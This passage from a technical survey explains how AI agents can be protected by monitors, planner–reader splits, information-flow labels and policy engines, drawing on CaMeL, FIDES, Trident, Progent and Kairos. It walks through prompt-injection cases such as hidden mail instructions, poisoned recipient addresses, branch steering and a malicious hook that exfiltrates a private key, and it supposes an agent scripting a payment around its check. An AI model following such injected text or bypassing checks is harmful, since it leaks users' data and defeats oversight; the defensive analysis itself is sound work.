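Rushby's alternative is to design the system as if each component had its own computer, with cables only where components need to communicate. His example is a device that encrypts a computer's messages before they enter a network. One component handles readable data on the computer's side, and another handles encrypted data on the network's side. The two must exchange message headers, so an unencrypted cable has to connect them. A small program called a censor checks that everything on this cable looks like a header. The software on the computer's side is too large to verify, but it does not need to be trusted. Apart from the encryption hardware and the physical separation, security depends only on the censor. Rushby claims only that a fairly simple censor can cut the illicit traffic to an acceptable level.

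A separation kernel lets all these components run on one processor. It must give each component an environment that the component cannot distinguish from its own machine, with only the permitted channels. The kernel contains no security policy, so engineers can verify it without studying what the components are for. They can also verify the censor as if it ran alone.

Rushby proposes proving that there are no hidden channels by cutting the permitted ones. In software, a channel is an object that one component writes and another reads. The verifier gives each component its own copy of the object, which cuts the channel, and then tries to prove that the components are completely isolated. If the proof succeeds, the permitted channels were the only ones.

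The proof has six conditions. When the processor runs an instruction for component A, A's view of the machine must change exactly as it would if A had a machine to itself, and component B's view must not change. The other four conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next instruction. Researchers have since completed computer-checked proofs of isolation for a working kernel, seL4.

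The kernel that Rushby describes ran on a PDP-11 minicomputer and took up about 5,000 words of memory. Its builders kept it small partly by leaving out scheduling, so each component ran until it yielded the processor. A faulty component could therefore stop all the others from running. The builders accepted this risk because they wanted to protect secrets, and a loss of service did not reveal any.

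### What a monitor can prevent

Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether kernels could guarantee more than security. He concluded that they can rule out certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it should not. A kernel that only restricts actions cannot rule out faults of omission, such as failing to pay an invoice.

A kernel of Rushby's kind can enforce only some rules. *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control* (Ammann, 1994) gives two conditions for it to enforce a rule P. The kernel must control every variable that P mentions, and nothing outside the kernel may be able to make P false. P must hold after every possible sequence of operations, including operations outside the kernel.

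Ammann's kernel for traffic lights refuses any command that would show green in two conflicting directions or cut short the pause between them. But a short circuit can still light two green lamps, because the kernel controls only the commands. Traffic lights already have a separate hardware unit that checks the actual signals and switches to flashing lights if they conflict. This unit requires a pause of only 2.6 seconds at every junction. If a traffic engineer has specified 4 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of red for one direction, the kernel rejects a pause of 5 seconds but the hardware accepts it.

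*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) likewise argues that safeguards for AI systems can suppress only events that the system controls and can use only information that they observe. The office assistant's payment check can compare an amount with a limit, but it cannot establish whether the supplier delivered the goods unless someone gives it a reliable record of deliveries.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out the general limits of monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor can use only the steps taken so far in the current run, and it must reject a forbidden run after a finite number of steps. Schneider proved that every rule such a monitor can enforce is a safety property. The monitor halts the program before it completes a bad prefix, an opening sequence of steps that makes a breach irreversible.

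A rule against sending messages after reading a file is a simple case. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". Once the program reads a file, the monitor changes state and halts any later attempt to send. This works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending. If the firm overlooked one, such as the reference line of a bank payment, confidential text could still get out even though the monitor enforced the rule as written.

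Monitors of this kind are easy to combine. Each one can only remove runs, so a system with several monitors obeys all their rules. The monitors also need the protection Anderson described, since a program that could rewrite a monitor's state or hide its own actions from it could get around the rule.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends the analysis to AI agents. A gate in front of irreversible tool calls can enforce a safety property if it gets correct answers to the questions in the rule and can track the relevant history. For example, to limit the total an assistant sends to each recipient in a day, the gate needs a running total for each recipient and a trusted clock. R3 sets no such limit, so the office assistant could send $2,000 in five payments of $400 without breaking R3.

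Many practical rules fall within these limits. *Agentproof* (2026) reports that all 15 practical agent safety policies in its evaluation were safety properties that simple monitors can check. The sample is small, but it suggests that a gate can enforce useful rules.

### Promises that something will happen

A monitor that can only halt a program cannot enforce liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

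Ray considers the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. If the gate allows an irreversible payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it also does so in runs where the confirmation would have come. A mechanism that can hold the payment back until the confirmation arrives can enforce the rule, but it has to do more than allow or refuse the payment.

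A monitor may be unable to enforce a safety property that involves a deadline. For example, the assistant might be required to pay every approved invoice within thirty days. As Schneider notes about time limits in general, a monitor cannot stop time from passing, and halting the assistant on day thirty does not pay the invoice. The firm would need a component that makes the payment itself, or at least alerts someone who can.

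### Secrecy and the comparison of runs

R2 is harder than it looks because an assistant can reveal a secret without copying any of it. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may tell people when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. The assistant offers slot 10 in a run where a busy slot contains an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 in a run where that busy slot contains a confidential interview. The same slots are free in both runs, so each offer is acceptable by itself. But the choice depends on the interview, so someone who knew this could learn about the interview from the offer.

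Their rule against such leaks compares two runs, t and t′. Let low(t) be the task and other ordinary inputs, hi(t) the sensitive information that the assistant may read, and D the part of it that the assistant may share. Let obs(t) be what the assistant discloses, and let α pick out the aspects that matter, such as which slots it offers. The rule is:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

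If two runs differ only in what the assistant may not share, it must disclose the same things in both. Because this rule compares two runs, no single run can break it. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore cannot detect any violation, however capable the model it uses.

Pandey and colleagues tested this with nine language models, which judged the scheduling runs one step at a time. Eight never blocked either run in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked a step in 3 of 30. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak in every trial and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17 of 30. The scenarios were artificial and show what monitors miss, but they don't measure how often real assistants leak. In a separate test of 80 episodes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such leak.

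To detect these leaks, a firm has to accept false alarms, audit collections of runs afterwards, or compare runs as they happen. If the assistant's choices are partly random, comparison gives only statistical evidence. The firm can also prevent the leaks by having the assistant write its reply from the permitted information alone. Labels that follow confidential data through the system can catch copied text, with some false alarms, but the scheduling assistant doesn't copy any confidential text.

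Schneider's analysis also implies that removing runs from a system can never break a safety property but can make a secret easier to infer. Suppose the recipient check stops a routine weekly report only when the attached file mentions a merger. A recipient who knows this can learn about the merger when the report doesn't arrive.

### Requirements about meaning

Even when R4 is written as a safety property, a gate has to recognise that a message is harmful. Ray's result about gates assumes that the questions in a rule are answered correctly, but for a question such as whether an email contains personal data, only a fallible judge is available. The gate can reliably block whatever the judge flags, but the firm has to estimate how often the judge is wrong to know whether this satisfies the requirement.

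### The trusted bases of R1 to R4

All four requirements depend on the execution layer, the sandbox that blocks other routes to the outside world, the host computer, and the people who can change the settings. The table lists what each requirement needs besides these shared parts.

| | What separate components can enforce | Additional members of the trusted base |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The assistant takes only kinds of action that the firm's software fixed before it opened outside text | The channel that keeps the user's request apart from outside text, the action list and the code that applies it |
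| R2 | Content with a confidentiality label goes only to permitted recipients | The labels and whoever assigns them, the list of recipients, the recipient check and the provider of a hosted model |
| R3 | The whole requirement | The payment check, the record of approvals, the login that identifies the approver and the payment service |
| R4 | Nothing that the harm monitor flags gets out | The harm monitor |

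R3 is the only requirement that ordinary code can enforce in full, but a person who approves every payment without reading it still satisfies R3. If the firm's aim is to prevent mistaken payments, the trusted base should also include the approver's attention and the screen that shows the payee and the amount. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents, includes the human operator in its trusted base whenever the software accepts an approval. Its trusted base also includes the Python interpreter, the storage system and the host's operating system, which are easy to forget.

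*PerMIT* (2026), a design for securing the memory of AI agents, suggests how R1's trusted base could leave out the model that turns the user's request into an action list. *PerMIT* isolates its text-interpreting components from the attacker but does not assume that they behave well. Its trusted base includes a channel that distinguishes typed commands from pasted text and tool output. The firm could likewise give the model only the user's request when the model writes the list. The model might still write a bad list, but outside text would not have influenced it. However, the list only approximates R1. If it allows both replying and paying, a letter may still influence which of the two the assistant does.

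For R2, the table covers only the labelled content that the assistant sends. The recipient check would not stop a leak like the scheduling assistant's, or prevent a permitted recipient from forwarding what they receive. *Agent libOS* does not claim to prevent such forwarding either.

R4 has the shortest entry in the table, but its trusted base is the weakest because its one additional member is a trained model that reads text written by the agent it is supposed to check.

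## Keeping outside text away from the agent's decisions

The surest way to stop outside text from determining the assistant's actions is to hide that text from the model that chooses them. Some model still has to read emails and other outside text, so *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes using two language models. A planner takes instructions from the user and can call tools, while a reader with no tools handles untrusted text. Ordinary software passes material between them without showing the planner what the reader has read or written.

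In 2025, Google DeepMind published CaMeL, which turned this pattern into a working system. CaMeL's planner writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). A purpose-built interpreter then runs the program.

### One request, step by step

Suppose someone at the firm types: "Send the draft contract to our client's lawyer. Her address is in the client's latest mail." The planner receives this request and a description of the tools, and nothing else. It writes a program such as:

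```
mail = get_latest_mail(sender="client")
address = ask_reader("Find the lawyer's address", mail, type=EmailAddress)
contract = open_file("draft contract")
send_mail(to=address, attachment=contract)
```

The interpreter then runs the four lines in order:

1. It fetches the mail and stores it under the name `mail`, without showing it to the planner.
2. It gives the mail and the question to the reader. The answer must have the form of an email address, and the interpreter stores it as `address`.
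3. It opens the contract.
4. It sends the contract to whatever address it has stored.

Suppose the mail contains a hidden instruction to forward last quarter's contracts to a stranger. The instruction may mislead the reader, but the reader cannot send anything. The program has no line that forwards those contracts, and nothing in the mail can add one, because the planner fixed the actions before the interpreter opened the mail, as R1 requires.

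This works only if the user wrote the request. Willison warns that anyone who pastes outside text into a request passes that text directly to the planner.

### Poisoned values

The split does much less to enforce R2, the confidentiality requirement. An attacker who can insert text into the mail might write, "Our lawyer has moved to a new firm, and this is her new address." The reader returns the attacker's address, and the interpreter sends the contract there. R1 still holds because the mail only filled in a detail of an action the user requested. The CaMeL paper identifies this flaw in Willison's pattern and adds labels to fix it.

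*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes the two labels that CaMeL attaches to each value. One records the value's sources and the other lists who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) gives precise rules for combining labels in FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft. Only those who may read every original value may read the combined value. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. The combined value's possible writers are all the possible writers of the originals, since any of them could have influenced the result.

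The interpreter checks these labels before every tool call. The firm could set two rules for sending mail:

- **Source rule.** The recipient's address must come from a trusted source, such as the user or the firm's address book.
- **Reader rule.** Every recipient must be a permitted reader of everything in the message.

The attacker's address fails both rules, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user. Costa and colleagues note that the reader rule alone limits where confidential content can go but does not stop an injection from influencing a call. The source rule alone would prevent an outsider from choosing the recipient but still let a user deliberately send a document to someone new.

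The source label shows where an address came from, not whether it is correct. The lawyer's real address would also fail the source rule if it appeared only in the mail, and the user would have to confirm it. But the rule does not depend on the reader's judgement. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a mathematical model of such agents and proves that, in this model, changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value that tests as trusted.

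Labels do not stop every leak. Costa and colleagues prove their guarantee for information that passes directly from one value to another. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer confidential information from its choices, as with the scheduling assistant. Preventing this would mean forbidding almost every visible action once the agent had read anything confidential, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

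The split can also remove one member of R2's trusted base. Willison points out that the reader can be a smaller model on the user's own machine. The company that hosts the planner would then see the user's requests but not the mail or files.

### CaMeL's results

"Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" tests CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments. The benchmark hides attackers' instructions in the data that the tools return. The paper reports that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo.

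Later reruns support this with respect to attacks. *Trident* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports that none of 909 attacks succeeded against CaMeL with either GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. *SecureClaw* (2026), which also presents a rival design, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL.

Task success was much lower. In the *Trident* rerun without attacks, CaMeL completed 42.3% of tasks with GPT-4.1 and 46.4% with Sonnet 4.5, while an undefended agent completed 82.5% and 86.6%. In the *SecureClaw* rerun, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks. Rivals have little incentive to tune CaMeL well, but Nikolaou and colleagues, who built on CaMeL, got a similar result of 49 of 97 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

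AgentDojo is less useful for measuring the defence's security benefit on newer models. The undefended Sonnet 4.5 agent also resisted every AgentDojo attack, and the *Trident* experiments excluded the latest models because developers train them to resist such injections. For these models, AgentDojo mostly measures the defence's drawbacks. The case for the defence is that its guarantee also covers attacks that no benchmark includes yet. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites a large public competition in which attackers had some success against every frontier model tested.

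### Checking the plan before it runs

A program written in advance can also be checked in advance. CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues added to CaMeL, converts the planner's program into a finite-state machine. Each state is a point in the program, labelled with facts such as which tool the program is calling and whether its arguments come from an untrusted source. A program called a model checker then tests every path through the machine against rules written in temporal logic. The source rule becomes:

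AG(send_mail called ⇒ recipient trusted)

A means "on every path" and G means "at every point". The contract program breaks this rule because its address comes from the reader. The model checker returns the path that breaks the rule, and the planner can rewrite the program before the interpreter opens any mail.

Temporal logic can also express liveness properties, such as "whoever opens an incident ticket must eventually resolve or escalate it". Unlike a monitor that only halts a program, a checker with access to the whole program can reject one that has no step to resolve or escalate the ticket. CaMeLoT treats tools as black boxes, so it can show that the program calls a tool to do this, but not that the call succeeds.

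Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeLoT and a simplified CaMeL on seven deliberately unsafe plans for a computer-security team, using rules that CaMeL was not built to express. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans and the simplified CaMeL caught one. CaMeLoT also completed 51 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, but these runs included no attacks, so there is no attack-success rate. CaMeLoT leaves the reader rule to CaMeL's runtime checks, because who may read a file is often unknown until the interpreter opens it.

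### Tasks that a fixed plan cannot finish

The main cost of a fixed plan is that some tasks cannot be planned before the agent has read something. Costa and colleagues define the difference exactly. Let D be the set of states that the data might be in, and let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete the task when the data is in state d. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every state:

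⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

Here a sequence of calls may refer to a value by name, as the contract program does with `address`. Sending the contract is data-independent because the same four calls work whatever address the mail contains. The task "Take care of what the caterer's mail asks for" is data-dependent because the calls depend on whether the caterer asks for a payment, a reply or a change of date.

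Costa and colleagues classify only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as data-dependent, so AgentDojo understates how much this separation would limit an assistant with open-ended work. *Trident* introduces another benchmark, ReplanInject, in which 43 of 45 tasks leave part of the plan to outside content. On this benchmark, CaMeL with GPT-4.1 let no attack succeed but completed the task in only 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs its policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377 the reader failed to extract the information the program needed.

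Some designers accept this limit. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper whose patterns prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks" in exchange for security. Others let outside text influence the plan but try to control how much.

### Branches written in advance

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent normally looks at the screen before every click. Here, the planner writes a program with a branch for each situation it expects, such as a cookie banner covering the page. A vision model looks at the screen to answer questions written into the program, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. These programs average 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's AgentDojo programs.

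An undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent completed 109 of the automatically scored tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer use. The fixed-plan version completed 31 of these on the first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts. The headline claim that the design retains 57% of performance is based on the five-attempt result (62 of 109). To get that performance in practice, a user would need a way to tell which attempt had worked.

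Injected instructions cannot add new actions to such a program, but outside content now determines which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues call an attack on this choice "branch steering". They hid a fake cookie banner in an advertisement, which the agent clicked, taking it to the attacker's website. They also altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the vision model returned the wrong place to click. Comparing the screen with the page's code, or asking a second model, did not reliably stop these attacks. Policies on tool calls are also hard to apply, because a click at given coordinates could do anything from closing a banner to deleting a file.

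The office assistant would have the same problem with a plan such as "if the supplier's mail confirms delivery, pay the invoice", because the supplier's text would determine whether the assistant pays. The plan meets the restated R1, which covers only the kinds of action, but it does not meet the original R1.

### Giving the planner limited answers

In FIDES, the planner chooses one step at a time, without needing a complete plan at the start, and receives only placeholders for untrusted values. If the next step depends on whether an email requests a meeting, the planner can get a yes or no from the reader. That answer is too short to carry an instruction, so the firm's policy may let the planner act on it. Allowing this gives up strict separation, because an attacker can still control which answer the planner receives.

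In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, FIDES stopped every attack that broke its policies. It completed 41% to 59% of tasks, depending on the environment, while the undefended agent completed 70% to 99%. The version they tested did not restrict the form of the reader's answers, so these figures do not measure how well yes-or-no answers work.

*Trident* adds a third model and caps the total influence of outside text. The planner model chooses actions without reading untrusted text. The data model reads that text but has no permissions. The policy model writes the rules for the task from the user's request, the tool descriptions and an administrator's root policy. It never receives the planner's proposals, since these may reflect an attacker's text. A reference monitor made of ordinary code checks the output of all three models.

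Suppose the user asks the assistant to deal with a caterer's mail, which contains an invoice. Before any component opens the mail, the policy model selects a rule that allows one payment of up to $5,000 to an account in the firm's vendor records. The planner then queries the data model to find out whether the mail contains an invoice and which vendor on file sent it. The planner may see these answers because each comes from a short list. The amount stays hidden from the planner, and the monitor passes it to the payment tool if it is within the limit. If the mail gives a new account number, the monitor blocks the payment because the number did not come from the vendor records. An attacker could still make the assistant pay the wrong vendor on file, or pay too much within the limit.

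The monitor counts every answer against a budget. An answer with n possible values uses log₂ n bits, so a yes or no uses 1 bit and a choice of three vendors uses about 1.58. A second budget covers what the planner learns from whether a call succeeds or fails. If the budgets are β and σ bits, and the user's inputs and all random choices are fixed, an attacker can produce at most 2^(β+σ) different sequences of visible actions and replies. If both budgets are zero, the attacker cannot change the sequence.

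This bound is real but loose in practice. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits of the first budget and 5 to 10 of the second, depending on the model. Even 24 bits in total allow nearly 17 million sequences, and one of them could be harmful if the policy permits it. The budgets in the experiments were also too high to take effect, so the security results come from the policies, the user's approvals and the hiding of outside text.

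*Trident* compares the designs using GPT-4.1. All figures are percentages of attacked runs, and the attack figures assume that the user approves every request.

| | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | ReplanInject: tasks completed | ReplanInject: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.9 | 34.1 | 20.2 | 68.1 |
| CaMeL | 46.4 | 0.0 | 9.8 | 0.0 |
| FIDES | 26.8 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
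| FIDES with approvals | 46.0 | 3.1 | 36.6 | 6.5 |
| Trident | 64.0 | 0.1 | 54.2 | 4.1 |

The version of FIDES with approvals lets the user allow a call that the policy would block. This improves task success, but the original guarantee no longer covers the calls the user allows. With Sonnet 4.5, this version completed 75.2% of attacked ReplanInject runs, more than Trident's 64.4%.

Across the four models tested, Trident completed 54% to 74% of attacked ReplanInject runs. It asked the user for approval about once per run. No attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, and at most 4.8% succeeded if the user approved everything. An attack designed against Trident raised the approve-everything rate to 10.0%. Real users fall between these extremes. The results were worst on the three tasks where the user said to do whatever a message asked. If the user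 approved everything, 14% to 28% of attacks on these tasks succeeded, because the attacker's instruction looked just like the ones the user wanted followed. With GPT-4.1, a ReplanInject run cost about eight times as much with Trident as with the undefended agent.

### Several cooperating agents

If the firm splits the assistant into several agents, protecting each one separately is not enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, all using CaMeL, in which a coordinator got data on job applicants from one agent and used another to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker's instruction in the database ended up in the summary, which the coordinator's program put into its message to the sending agent. That agent treated the coordinator as its user, so its planner read the instruction and added a step that sent the applicants' data to an outside address.

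The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Data travels with its labels, and the receiving planner never reads it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked cases for each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. The undefended models differed widely, with 36.1% of attacks succeeding against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5.

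On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without policies on where data may go, so the results apply to R1 and not R2.

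### What R1 and R2 still share

The planner and reader split gives R1 and R2 partly separate components. How separate they are depends on the design:

| | Interpreter or monitor | Administrator | Source labels | Reader lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, one agent with a fixed plan | X | X | 0 | 0 |
| R1, planner that receives answers, or several agents | X | X | X | 0 |
| R2 | X | X | X | X |

With one agent and a fixed plan, R1 does not need labels, because the planner finishes before any outside text arrives. FIDES and Trident use source labels to decide what may reach the planner, and multi-CaMeL uses them to keep outside text out of instructions. These designs handle more tasks or more agents, but they make the two requirements less independent, because an error in the labels can break R1 as well as R2.

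Both requirements always depend on the interpreter. Peters-Gill and colleagues accept the criticism in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's interpreter misses some dependencies. For example, a program might set a value to "no" and change it to "yes" only if an email mentions a merger. If the email doesn't mention one, the line that changes the value never runs, and the value may keep its trusted label even though it depends on the email. In a single agent with a fixed plan, this error threatens R2. In Multi-CaMeL, which uses the same interpreter, it could also let outside text influence an instruction, which would break R1.

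The other shared component is the administrator, who chooses the tools whose descriptions the planner reads, decides which sources count as trusted and writes the policy. If the administrator marks the firm's calendar as trusted, but outsiders can add invitations to it, Trident's planner will read their text directly. An overly permissive policy rule can also let an attack through while every other component works as designed. Only one AgentDojo attack succeeded against Trident even with a careful user. It told the agent to visit a web page, which the root policy allowed any task to do without approval.

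## Checks and backup controllers outside the model

Even when outside text is hidden from the planner, the model may propose a bad payment because it misread a request or because the administrator wrote a loose rule. R3, which forbids payments above $500 without human approval, has to hold in those cases too. Ordinary code can enforce R3 because it only needs to check the payment amount and the approval, regardless of why the model proposed the payment.

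### One payment through a policy engine

Suppose the model reads an invoice and proposes this call:

```
pay_invoice(payee="Northgate Paper", account="4471", amount=800, currency="USD", invoice="1042")
```

The scaffold passes the call to a policy engine, which allows a payment only if the amount is at most $500 or a matching approval exists. The engine works in four steps:

1. It checks the form of the call, and refuses it if the amount is missing or negative.
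2. It collects the facts that the rule needs. The amount is in the call, though an invoice in euros would also require an exchange rate. Approvals come from a record that only the approval screen can write to.
3. It reaches a verdict. This amount is above the limit and the record contains no approval for it, so the engine holds the payment.
4. It shows the payment to a person. If the person approves, the engine sends the stored call to the bank and marks the approval as used. Otherwise, it refuses the call and returns the reason to the model.

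An approval has to match the payee, account, amount and invoice. If it covered only the invoice number, the model could get approval for $800 and then submit $8,000 under the same number.

None of these steps requires understanding the model. The same call and the same approval record always produce the same verdict, so the firm can test the engine without running a model. It can try payments of $499.99, $500 and $500.01, then try approvals that have already been used or don't match the call. Engineers can also prove properties of an engine this simple.

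The facts a check relies on need as much care as the rule it enforces. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, added similar checks to simulated agents for airline bookings, cars and medical records. The airline agent's cancellation tool originally took only a ticket number, so a check could not tell whether the customer owned the ticket. The researchers added a user ID so that the check could compare it with the ticket's owner. Six of the 16 airline tools and six of the eight medical tools needed extra fields like this.

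In these tests the agent filled in the extra fields. That is enough to catch accidental mistakes, but a manipulated agent could enter the owner's ID. For R3, the approval therefore has to come from the approver's own login.

### Which rules ordinary code can check

Hong and colleagues examined the 126 rules for their three agents and judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of them. Only five of the 93 required tracking the order of events or the flow of information. Simple measures were enough for the rest, such as comparing fields or asking the user to confirm.

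Most of the other rules concerned tone, invented information, the order of a conversation or common sense. Engineers can sometimes replace such a rule with a cruder one that code can enforce. "Do not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks" requires judgement, but code can block the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation". The firm made a similar substitution when it restated R1 as a list of permitted actions.

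The 74% figure probably overstates what ordinary code can do, because Hong and colleagues had to choose benchmarks with checkable rules. Only seven of the 80 agent benchmarks they reviewed had such rules. A language model wrote the medical rules.

When the rules were only in the prompt, agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks. The checks necessarily reduced this to zero, since they reject every call that breaks one of those rules. Task success did not fall, which is the more informative result. GPT-5's success rate rose from 59% to 72% as a car assistant and from 68% to 70% as an airline agent. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal with a reason helps the agent try something better.

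*VerAct* (Nguyen) reports a larger experiment with the same division of work. A language model proposes each action, and a symbolic checker verifies that it is safe using explicit rules, such as medication limits, financial thresholds and the required order of steps. Across 28,080 episodes with four models, VerAct achieved 80.1% success with no violations, while guardrails based on code generation achieved 15.4%.

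Nguyen also tried having language models verify the actions, which lowered performance by 41%. Confusion about time accounted for 62.9% of the failures and arithmetic errors for 33.5%. Code handles time and arithmetic well, so the experiment supports a symbolic checker for R3 but provides little evidence about R4, which depends on the meaning of a text. Self-review is also weak because a model that produces an unsafe plan can justify it, as the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out.

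### Where the check sits

R3 holds only if every payment goes through the engine. Suppose the assistant can also run scripts, and a file those scripts can read contains the bank login. The model could write a script that submits an $8,000 payment directly to the bank. This would violate R3, even though the engine would still pass all its tests. To prevent this, the firm can keep the login in a payment service outside the sandbox and block the sandbox from connecting to the bank.

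Checks outside the model can easily miss some of an agent's tool calls. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes this gap in its own checking system. Users can install Progent as a proxy that relays calls between the agent and its tools, without changing the agent's code. But the proxy misses calls to built-in tools that don't go through it. Developers can cover those tools as well by embedding Progent in the agent's code.

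*Kairos* puts the check at the boundary of the virtual machine that runs the whole agent. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts all cross this boundary as file or network operations, so the check covers all of them. The disadvantage is that a network request reveals less about its purpose than a call named `pay_invoice`.

| | Check on tool calls | Check at the isolation boundary |
|---|---|---|
| What it can observe | The tool's name and arguments | The file or network destination, and the data sent |
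| A rule that suits it | No payment above $500 without approval | No data to unapproved destinations |
| What it can miss | Scripts and built-in tools that bypass it | The purpose of an operation |
| Changes to the agent | Sometimes | None |

To enforce R3 at the boundary alone, the firm would need a monitor that can find the amount in the bank's message format. It is easier to check the amount at the tool call and use the boundary for R0, the requirement that nothing gets out except through the execution layer. *Kairos* likewise treats the two placements as complementary.

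### Holding an action until its effects are clear

Some actions look harmless until later. In an example from *Kairos*, a coding agent follows a web guide that tells it to install a hook, a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of the project. This hook sends the user's private key to an attacker, but refusing all hooks would block ordinary work because many projects use them.

Kairos can release an action, refuse it, or hold it while the agent continues. Here it holds the hook. When the agent then saves a version, the hook runs inside the virtual machine and tries to send out the key, but the policy blocks it. Based on that evidence, Kairos discards the hook before it reaches the user's real files.

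How Kairos holds an action depends on the type of action. It writes file changes to a copy that only the agent can see. It delays requests that would change something elsewhere, and gives the agent a stand-in reply. It has to decide at once about requests that fetch information, because the agent needs the answer to continue.

If Kairos held the $800 payment this way, the assistant could still draft an email telling the supplier that the money was on its way. Kairos would then have to settle the payment before the email was sent, because the email would rely on a stand-in for the bank's reply.

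Fixed rules make most decisions. They release an action if its recipient, destination or command came from a trusted source and the destination is allowed to receive the data. They refuse anything the operator has explicitly forbidden. Every other action is held for an "oracle", which may be a person or a language model. The oracle can release a held action but cannot overrule a refusal. R3 would still need its own rule, because these rules could release an $800 payment to a trusted supplier without anyone's approval.

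On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. When the experimenters refused every action that would have gone to the oracle, attack success stayed about the same but task completion fell to 42.7%. In these tests, the fixed rules provided the security, and holding actions for the oracle instead of refusing them preserved the agent's usefulness.

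Kairos did worse in harder conditions. Against an attacker that rewrote its instructions after each failure, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, mostly on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, the agent completed 37.1% of attacked tasks with Kairos and 55.5% without it, because later steps often depended on the real result of a held action.

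These benchmarks simulate their tools, so an adapter presented each tool call to Kairos as if it had crossed the boundary. The results therefore measure how well Kairos decides, but not whether its boundary catches everything.

### Limiting the tools for each task

R3 applies to every task, but many other limits depend on what the user asks for. Progent gives each task a list of permitted tools and arguments, and blocks any other call. A language model writes the list from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Outside text can influence those proposals, so Progent compares each new list with the old one.

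Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. Progent accepts a new policy P′ automatically only if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

In other words, P′ allows only calls that P allowed. An SMT solver, a program that decides logical questions of this kind, checks this. Any other change requires approval, so the set of permitted calls cannot grow between approvals.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a colleague's mail:

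1. The first policy allows only a search for that mail.
2. The mail asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a chat service. The model proposes adding the tools for this, and the user approves the larger policy.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model limits posting to that name, and Progent accepts the smaller policy automatically.
4. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this misleads the model into proposing a mail-sending tool, the solver detects the expansion and Progent asks for approval.

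Progent can also express R3:

```
forbid pay_invoice when amount > 500, fallback: request user inspection
```

The firm would make this a generic rule, which Progent applies before the task's rules. The model that writes the task's rules cannot weaken the generic rule, so R3's trusted base does not include that model. The trusted base for the task's own limits includes both the model that writes the first policy and whoever approves expansions to that policy.

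With GPT-4o, Progent's checks on the agent's calls cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These tests assumed a careless user who approves every expansion of the policy. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. This review took little effort because only 6% of policy updates were expansions.

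Progent did worse in other tests. *Kairos*, which presents a rival system, found that 11.5% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Progent with GPT-4.1. On AgentDyn, Progent completed only 6.7% of tasks even without attacks.
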